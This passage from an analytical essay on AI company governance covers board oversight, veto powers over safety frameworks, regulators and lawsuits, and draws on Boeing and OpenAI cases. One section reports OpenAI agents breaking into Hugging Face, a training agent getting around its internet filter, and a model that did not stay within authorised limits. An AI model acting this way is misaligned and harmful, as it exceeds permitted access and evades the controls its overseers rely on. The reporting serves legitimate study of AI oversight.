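These pressures are unusually well documented in aviation because two crashes led to several official inquiries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners but has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers' engineers. From 2009, Boeing ran this work through an in-house unit whose members acted for the FAA when they judged whether a design met its rules. But Boeing selected and paid them, and they reported to Boeing managers. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 members.

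Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found several occasions when Boeing employees who represented the FAA failed to alert the agency to possible safety problems. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

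The pressure was greater because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training to fly the MAX. On Southwest's first order of 150 planes, a decision that MCAS required such training would have cost Boeing $150 million.

The FAA also lacked information. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he described the result as catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing did not share this with the FAA. In a 2021 deal to avoid prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

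The regulator's own staff also faced pressure. FAA specialists gave the committee examples of managers overruling them at Boeing's request. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives.

Delegation still has defenders. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA should keep it. The FAA had relied on delegation for decades, and between February 2009 and April 2018 no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline. Manufacturers' engineers also know their designs far better than a small government office could.

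Congress kept delegation but made the representatives less dependent on their employers. Under a law passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve each new member of a unit like Boeing's, and company supervisors may not interfere with the members' work for the agency. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish members through their salaries or their place in the order of layoffs.

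AI companies' evaluators usually have less protection than Boeing's representatives because they have no regulator to report to. A confidential survey like Boeing's would be a cheap way to find out how much pressure they feel, especially if someone outside the company published the results.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Formally, OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much power over a chief executive as any board could. Its directors owed their duties to the organisation's charitable purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that usually only directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties. Piedmont Exedra reported that the law professor David Schizer, a paid expert for Elon Musk, testified in 2026 that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission.

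On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used this power to dismiss Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

By Monday more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned. They accused the board of providing no evidence against Altman, Fortune (2023) reported. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, and Sutskever himself.

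Meanwhile, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports, investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. Microsoft could do even more damage, since Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

If the directors had refused to back down, they might soon have been governing an organisation with hardly any employees.

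Altman returned after five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned, leaving only D'Angelo.

Money doesn't fully explain the revolt. Employees had heard almost nothing about why the board acted, and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite owning a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion in May 2026. He then changed sides because, he testified, "the company would be destroyed" otherwise (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

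### What the Musk trial added

Much of what the public knows about the directors' reasons comes from Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk owns a competing AI company, and OpenAI argued that he was suing mainly to undermine a rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Several witnesses had fallen out with Altman. But they spoke under oath, and people with quite different roles in the crisis described similar problems.

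Sutskever had considered trying to remove Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document alleging a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

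McCauley's testimony shows how much OpenAI's board relied on Altman, whom it was supposed to oversee. She had joined in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She came to doubt that the directors could trust what Altman told them. Toner testified at the trial that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because the board was used to knowing little (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

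Musk's lawyers also claimed that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Answering a hypothetical question, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He had no role in establishing whether the claim was true.

The trial also revealed that after dismissing Altman, the directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about the idea.

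Text messages from 21 November 2023 show Altman discussing the new board with Microsoft's executives before his return. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. Microsoft's president thought the economist Larry Summers was "too risky", according to GeekWire, but Summers joined anyway.

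Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions for directors. When Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't suggested anyone with a background in safety, Nadella said that he didn't think safety was the problem and that he wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She left after OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024. Her account fits the idea that the crisis weakened oversight, but the company might have closed the same teams under the old board.

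The directors didn't dismiss Altman for breaking a particular safety rule, so the crisis mainly tested whether a board could enforce its authority. The board failed partly because it prepared poorly. It had Sutskever's 52 pages but gave staff and Microsoft no detailed explanation, and it had not secured a new chief executive the staff would follow. Nadella called its handling of the matter "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. A better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff on its side, though it would still have needed Microsoft's servers.

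### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic came under similar pressure from the US government, which was also its customer. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it began to insist on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses".

Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine can kill without a person deciding to. When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop those two restrictions as well, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

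President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that bars military contractors from using its products in their work for the department. He did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
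|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin blocked it in March 2026, and permanently on 27 August | A panel upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism | Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations |
| Position in late November 2026 | Anthropic's victory still in effect | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

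Lin's March order also halted Trump's ban on federal use, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. She wrote that, according to its own records, the Pentagon made the designation because of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. In August she found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The Pentagon may still lawfully choose another supplier, as MeriTalk reported.

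The appeals court judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing authorised military work.

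Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic makes the related argument in its petition for a rehearing that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor.

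The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, noting that it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

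Keeping these two commitments hurt Anthropic, and its leaders could have avoided the conflict by giving way. No one outside the company could have forced them to refuse. But by its own account, Anthropic had already given up its other restrictions on military use during the negotiations.

Anthropic also dropped its promise of a unilateral pause in the same week as the confrontation. A long pause could have made it lose its place among the leading developers, while refusing two uses of Claude lost it some customers. The limits on those two uses were also specific enough that customers, staff and journalists could easily have noticed if the company abandoned them. A vaguer promise to use AI responsibly would have been much easier to reinterpret.

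If the appeals court's ruling stands, an AI company that openly builds safety limits into its product could face the same designation, however honest its reasons. Its leaders would have to weigh that threat when deciding whether to make a safety commitment and whether to keep it.

### The US AI Safety Institute

Public bodies that test AI models can lose their purpose when their political superiors change. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an executive order by President Biden. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and technical standards but doesn't regulate companies.

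The institute was small and could not compel anyone. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget year, while the British government had already committed £100 million to its equivalent. Paul Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety after leaving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release so it could test them and suggest improvements.

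These agreements were voluntary, so the institute depended on the companies as well as on the administration. A company that disliked the institute's findings could have offered less access next time.

No statute protected the mandate of the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators.

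The new mandate narrowed the institute's work in some ways and extended it in others.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Companies | Voluntary testing of new models | Voluntary testing, and the industry's main point of contact in government |
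| Foreign governments | Cooperation with similar institutes on shared methods | Opposition to foreign rules that burden American companies |
| Foreign models | Not a main focus | Assessment of rivals' systems, including possible hidden weaknesses |

CAISI kept its core technical role. In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation that found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than leading American models and were easier to hijack. These findings are useful for security, but they also suited an administration that wanted to promote American AI, so they provide little evidence about whether CAISI would publish an equally critical report on an American company.

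This was an open change, which Mahoney and Thelen might call conversion. A government may reasonably decide that a small agency should concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, where harm is easier to measure. But the same office now promotes American companies abroad and tests their models at home, so officials who must do both have a reason to avoid embarrassing those companies.

The evidence that the industry captured the institute is weak. In October 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were among more than 60 companies and organisations that urged Congress to give the institute a permanent basis in law. If Congress had done so, the next administration could still have replaced the institute's leaders, but it would have found it harder to change the mandate just by announcing a new one.

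### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is important evidence that people do not always give way to pressure. In July, a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

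On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). For two weeks it also stopped some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

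A second round began on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models worked with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

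OpenAI's framework probably explains part of this. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical", so the August restrictions on Astra were roughly what one would expect. The framework explains the September decisions less well. If the Midas Project is right that the framework leaves out loss of control, which is close to the problem OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, then the company's leaders held the model back when their main safety rules didn't clearly require it.

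The incidents look like a stronger cause of the pauses. The August pauses came within weeks of the discovery about Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to the agent that escaped its filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI was responding to things its systems had already done. This fits Marver Bernstein's expectation that oversight revives after a scandal.

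Outside scrutiny was growing too. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and by mid-September a senator had opened an investigation. The Federal Trade Commission was also examining AI companies, though its inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role. Another breach would have given these investigators more to investigate, so caution was also in OpenAI's commercial interest.

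Scrutiny is a weaker explanation for the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders had not seen the tests, so OpenAI could have released the model and described the results vaguely. Instead, its testers reported a problem, and its leaders gave up a planned release because of it. A working internal safeguard should produce that result, even if recent events made the leaders more willing to listen.

The August pauses were also a fairly minor setback for OpenAI, which began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. The September pause was potentially a bigger setback because it had no fixed end. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards, and its own leaders would decide when that was.

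## Separating the power to propose from the power to veto

A company could divide a decision like OpenAI's September pause between two groups instead of leaving it to its leaders alone. One group would have proposal power, the right to propose a change, and the other would have veto power, the right to block a change but not to write a different one. Which group gets which power affects how much a safety rule can be weakened.

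### Why the proposer has the advantage

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models referendums on local spending. In the model, an official who wants as much money as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, they get a fallback already set by law. Voters who want a medium-sized budget cannot propose one, so they approve a large budget whenever the fallback seems even worse.

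Oregon's school districts worked roughly this way. A school board needed voters' approval to spend more than a statutory amount, which depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Where that amount was very low, voters who rejected a generous budget risked badly underfunded schools, so the board could ask for more.

The same logic applies to a safety rule. In this invented example, strictness runs from 0 (no rule) to 10, and the current rule is at 8. The company wants 3 and the safety body wants 7. Each prefers a level closer to its own number, and accepts a proposal if it likes the proposal and the current rule equally.

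If the company proposes and the safety body can only veto, the rule falls to 6. The current rule is one point stricter than the safety body would like, so the body will accept a rule that is one point too lax. The rule then stays at 6 because the safety body prefers 6 to anything lower and will veto any more cuts.

If the safety body proposes and the company can veto, the rule falls only to 7. The company prefers 7 to 8, and the safety body has no reason to propose anything lower.

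If there is no rule to start with, a company that writes the first draft gets 3, because the safety body prefers a weak rule to none. A safety body that writes the draft can get 6, because 6 is as far from the company's preference as having no rule. If the company needed a positive reason to agree, the safety body would have to settle for just under 6.

| Starting rule | Company proposes, safety body can veto | Safety body proposes, company can veto |
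|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 |

The power to propose changes the result by one point when the rule starts at 8, but by three points when there is no rule. Companies wrote their own safety frameworks, mostly from scratch, so they held this power when it had a large effect.

The top row is more surprising, because a rule that starts at 10 can end up at 4, while one that starts at 7 stays there. If a rule is much stricter than its own defenders think sensible, they may accept a drastic cut to get rid of it. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite might be an example, since Holden Karnofsky described some of the old requirements as ones nobody expected to meet. But outsiders don't know which alternatives the board considered or what its members would have preferred.

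### What new appointments can do

The safety body's veto holds the rule at 6 only while its members' views stay the same. If new appointments move the body's preference from 7 to 5, the rule is again one point stricter than the body wants. The body will now accept 4, so the company proposes 4.

If the current rule is q and the vetoing body prefers a lower number v, the body will accept any number down to 2v − q. The company can therefore lower the rule by twice the gap between q and v, unless it reaches its own preferred number first.

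Appointing stricter members later does not undo the cut. If the body's preference returned to 7, the rule would stay at 4, because the company would neither propose an increase nor accept one. A few lenient appointments can therefore do lasting damage, so a secure veto requires secure rules for choosing who holds it. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) compares institutions to shells, because their results depend on who occupies them.

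The rule can recover if the company changes its mind, perhaps after an accident. Suppose the company's preference rose from 3 to 6. The rule would then rise from 4 to 6 if the company proposed the change, or to 7 if the safety body did.

The example also suggests that, under a veto, the rule would weaken in sudden steps after changes in membership and stay the same for long periods in between. If a major loosening came soon after several new members joined, an outsider would have reason to ask who chose them.

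### When extra vetoes add nothing

The political scientist George Tsebelis defined a "veto player" in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as a person or group that must agree before a rule can be changed. He found that rules are generally harder to change when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart and when each group is more united.

The number of bodies with a veto does not by itself show how well a rule is protected. In the example, a third body that preferred 5 would add no protection, because it would support any cut from 8 that both the company and the safety body accepted. Tsebelis calls such a veto "absorbed" in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). A third body that preferred 8, however, would block every cut. An AI company can therefore add several committees without making its rules any harder to weaken.

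A veto also does little if the company can get the same result another way. According to Tsebelis, when France's President Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from a right-wing government, the government passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws. A company whose board could veto changes to its safety framework might likewise move a promise into a document that the board doesn't control.

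Majority voting creates another weakness. Suppose a safety committee has three members, one of whom cares only about tests for biological weapons, one about protecting model weights and one about outside audits. The rule on each subject starts with a strictness score of 8. The company proposes cutting the first rule by three points and raising the other two by one, and wins by two votes to one. It then does the same with the second rule and the third. The scores go from 8, 8, 8 to 5, 9, 9, then to 6, 6, 10, and finally to 7, 7, 7. A majority approved each change, but every member ended up with a weaker rule on the subject she cared about.

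Foresight is not always enough to prevent this, although members who looked ahead might refuse the first deal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models voters who foresee later proposals. If one person can keep making proposals, she still gets her favourite outcome, whatever the starting rule. The result requires a condition on voters' preferences that holds in many settings where policies have several parts. Giving each of the three members a veto would have stopped the company at its first proposal.

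These models leave out a lot. Rosenthal himself says in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A real company may misjudge what its safety body will accept, ask for too much and get nothing. Members of the body may threaten to resign or go public. The company may also know far more about its AI models than the body does, which would help it present a weak proposal as a strict one. The examples are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

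### Who can block what at three companies

Roth's *OpenAI has a new safety team* reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024, led by chief executive Sam Altman, with a mandate to make recommendations. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Company leaders would brief it on safety tests before major releases, and it could delay a release until its concerns were addressed, according to Jay Peters of The Verge. The committee, now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has four members and can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe, according to an Associated Press interview with Kolter carried by UNB.

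The committee has a formal veto over releases, which is different from a veto over changes to OpenAI's safety framework. The strength of this veto also depends on what happens if the committee is split. Two worried members out of four could stop a release if approving it requires a majority, but not if delaying it does.

The release of GPT-6 Astra should have been an important test of the committee. OpenAI classified the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. The committee may have insisted on stronger safeguards first, which would suggest that the veto works, or it may have approved what the company had already decided.

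At Anthropic, the board can veto amendments to the safety framework. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can't, but it can veto some decisions based partly on the risk from rivals' models. The Trust's power to replace most of the directors may matter more than either veto.

Anthropic's change log lists the amendments the company adopted, so readers cannot tell from it whether the board rejected any drafts or the company softened any to win the board's approval.

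Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under its February 2025 framework, an appropriate governance body had to approve a safety case, a written argument that the risks were acceptable, before a model that reached a danger threshold could go on general release. The framework named several councils that might review the company's plans, including one on responsibility and safety and one on artificial general intelligence. Senior employees lead those councils, so Google controls both the proposal and the veto.

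| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Company leaders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company staff |
| Who has a formal veto | Safety and Security Committee, over releases | Board, over amendments; Trust, over some decisions to go ahead | Internal councils, over releases of models that reach a threshold |
| Known use of the veto | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
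| Who appoints the veto holders | Probably the OpenAI Foundation's board | Trust elects most directors; trustees choose their successors | Google |

The lack of known vetoes is hard to interpret. A company that expects a refusal may fix the problem before it asks, so a committee with a strong veto may rarely need to use it. A committee that approves everything would leave the same record. Publishing the number of proposals that a committee rejected, delayed or sent back for changes would help tell these cases apart.

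### A mandatory safety committee

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that American states require every AI startup to set up a board safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. They compare the committee to the audit, pay and nominating committees of public companies. It would review a compliance framework, recommend the framework to the board and require regular audits.

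The proposal does not describe a veto, but it could still give the committee considerable power if the board had to accept or reject the recommended framework as a whole, because the board could then adopt only what the committee proposed. If the board could rewrite the framework first, the committee would only be advising it. A law could bar the board from amending the committee's text, or require it to publish the original alongside its own version.

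Appointments are a more serious problem. Fan and Nguyen suggest publishing a list of possible members on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, which represents startup investors. They also note that venture capital firms often hold most of a startup's votes. Investors could therefore choose the experts meant to restrain the company, even if each expert met the legal test of independence. The proposal would also have to extend beyond startups to cover Google or Meta.

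### A citizens' council

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes letting randomly chosen citizens select AI constitutions, the documents of values and rules that developers train their models to follow. After three months of briefings, a representative council of 100 Americans would serve for two years and select three constitutions. A company would have to train its models on one of the three to win federal contracts that require it.

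The council could not write a constitution from scratch. It would choose from drafts by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. This openness is valuable because proposers in Romer and Rosenthal's model have so much power only when nobody else can offer an alternative. If companies submitted drafts with strictness of 2, 3 and 4, a council that wanted 7 could do no better than 4. A public draft at 7 would let the council choose the strictness it wanted.

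But a company would need to adopt only one of the three constitutions the council selects. If the council chose constitutions at 7, 6 and 4, a company that preferred 3 would adopt the one at 4. The weakest of the three would be the minimum in practice, so the council would have to judge its third choice as carefully as its first.

Random selection makes the council hard to pack, but the government could still influence it through CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models. CAISI would probably help prepare the briefings, would analyse the drafts, and could call the council back and suggest amendments if AI capabilities changed. CAISI also represents the industry's interests abroad, so the briefings could instead come from another agency or from several organisations that disagree with one another.

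Frazier's plan would not protect most of the commitments in a safety framework, because a constitution governs the model's behaviour and not the company's. A company could follow an excellent constitution and still cancel a promise to pause.

### Simulating members who act in bad faith

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to test whether hostile citizens could corrupt a public process for writing an AI constitution. Each run had 1,000 simulated citizens and 100 rounds. In each round, about twenty citizens proposed a provision, and a committee of 50 decided what to adopt. Half the committee members were AI developers, all modelled as honest, and half were randomly chosen citizens.

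Honest committee members correctly identified proposals as harmful or harmless 85% of the time, and hostile members voted the wrong way 95% of the time. A proposal passed if at least half the committee supported it, and a run succeeded if at least 90% of the provisions in the final document were harmless.

Some hostile citizens proposed harmful provisions, an attack the study calls capture. Others falsely claimed that existing provisions were in serious dispute, which used up the committee's time. The table gives the largest share of hostile citizens at which at least 95% of runs still succeeded.

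| Attack | Largest share of hostile citizens the process could withstand |
|---|---|
| Harmful proposals | 55% |
| Half of hostile citizens using each attack | 65% |
| False disputes | 80% |

These averages can hide sudden failures. When 60% of citizens were hostile and proposed harmful provisions, 98% of the provisions in the typical run were harmless, but 27% of runs failed.

The more important limitation is that the simulation assumes developers are honest. It therefore tests whether the public might corrupt the process, whereas the main risk in erosion is that the company might. If instead all 25 developers were hostile and all 25 citizens honest, the simulation's voting rates imply that a harmful proposal would get 27.5 votes on average and a harmless one 22.5. Since a proposal needs 25 votes to pass, the committee would usually adopt harmful proposals and reject harmless ones.

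Beltoft and colleagues found that giving developers 75% of the seats protected the process almost completely, though they acknowledge that this leaves citizens with less power. If the developers themselves are the danger, this majority would make the process more vulnerable.

Even with no hostile citizens, the committee finished with a backlog of 465 items because it could consider only 20 per round. False disputes made the backlog much worse and kept more than half of the harmless proposals out of the document on average. A company with unlimited proposal power could overload a safety body in the same way, perhaps without meaning to. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework contained 86 material changes, which is a lot for a part-time board to judge one by one.

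Beltoft and colleagues also suggest keeping the losing side's text in the constitution when a serious disagreement persists. Readers could then see if the same group lost every time and ask whether someone had captured the process.

### A veto over core rules only

A board could avoid much of this workload by limiting a safety body's veto to a few core rules, such as the danger thresholds and the conditions for halting a release. Staff could then improve a test or update a reporting schedule without a vote. Beltoft and colleagues favour a similar division for AI constitutions, with fairly fixed basic commitments and more flexible working rules.

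A veto limited to core rules seems a practical compromise, but a company could weaken a core rule by changing a definition elsewhere, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in a footnote. The veto would need to cover the definitions those rules depend on, and the safety body would need the final say over which rules count as core.

### Deadlock, slow tightening and blurred responsibility

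Separating the two powers can leave a bad rule in place. In the strictness example, no rule between 3 and 7 can change, because the company blocks every increase and the safety body blocks every cut. A safety rule stuck at 7 is much better than one stuck at 4. Tsebelis takes no side on whether such stability is good, since that depends on whether people like the current rule.

He also argues that judges and officials gain power when a political system can't change its laws. In an AI company, that power would probably go to the staff who interpret the framework, so a deadlock over its text could make the commitments more likely to erode in the way staff apply them.

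Slow tightening is a particular concern because tests can fall behind the models, and a company with a veto could block an update. One answer is to bar the company from releasing new models until the two sides agree on a rule, which would put the fallback close to 10 in strictness. The safety body could then propose 7, and the company would accept. But if the company made the proposal, it could get 4 with the same fallback. A strict fallback therefore works best when the safety body makes the proposal.

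That arrangement would give the safety body great power over the business and could cause costly delays if its members were careless or wrong. A milder version would let the body impose a temporary restriction, for example 90 days, while the company prepared a response.

Sharing power can also make it harder to know whom to blame. After a harmful release, the company could point to the committee's approval, while the committee could say the company had given it poor information. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its safety committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which leaves it unclear who would prevail if the two disagreed.

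Clear records would solve much of this problem. The company could sign each proposal and list the evidence it had supplied, and each committee member could record their vote and the reason for it. Some details would have to stay secret for security, but the company could still publish who proposed a change, who could have stopped it and how they voted.

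## Enforcement from outside the company

Good records of who approved a harmful release are of little use unless someone outside the company can act on them. Outside enforcement needs someone who can detect a breach, someone who can bring a case, and a penalty large enough to make breaking the rule unprofitable. Many arrangements for AI lack at least one of these.

### Who may sue

Courts normally hear a case only from someone with standing, meaning a legally recognised stake in the dispute. Most people who think an AI company has broken a safety promise have no standing to sue.

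The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their duties. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no beneficiaries of that kind, because it is a "purpose trust", whose trustees pursue a goal instead of serving particular people. The trust agreement therefore has to name its enforcers. According to Morley and colleagues, these are the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Neither has much reason to sue trustees for being too lenient with the company.

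Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance profit against a stated public benefit. The law also lets stockholders sue over that balance if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A few wealthy critics of a listed company could therefore afford to qualify. They would struggle to win, though, because the law protects directors whose decisions are informed, disinterested and not plainly unreasonable.

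The main enforcer for a charity is the state attorney general. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether a donor could also enforce a charity's promises. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, alleging that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit that shared its research openly into a closed, profit-making business. He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case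 against OpenAI*).

OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing because he was only a donor and because he had given the money through intermediaries. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026, in an order reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*. She explained that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California until 1964. The state's supreme court then allowed suits by others with a "sufficient special interest", such as trustees, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, which had accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery but had not hired anyone qualified to fill it.

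To use this route, a donor must have given money for a specific purpose. Musk said his gifts came on condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open-source, while OpenAI said they came with no conditions. The judge left that question for the trial.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. The cut-off dates for the three claims were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, so the case did not resolve whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

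Deadlines for lawsuits are a particular problem when a commitment erodes gradually, because the first small steps may not provide enough evidence of harm, and the deadline may have passed by the time the pattern is obvious. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he couldn't have understood the full extent of the change before 2023. OpenAI replied that Altman had sent him the terms of its first for-profit company in 2018. Musk had also written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which made it harder for him to claim he had noticed nothing.

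Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would struggle to win, according to Fortune (2026). His company xAI also appealed to that court that summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

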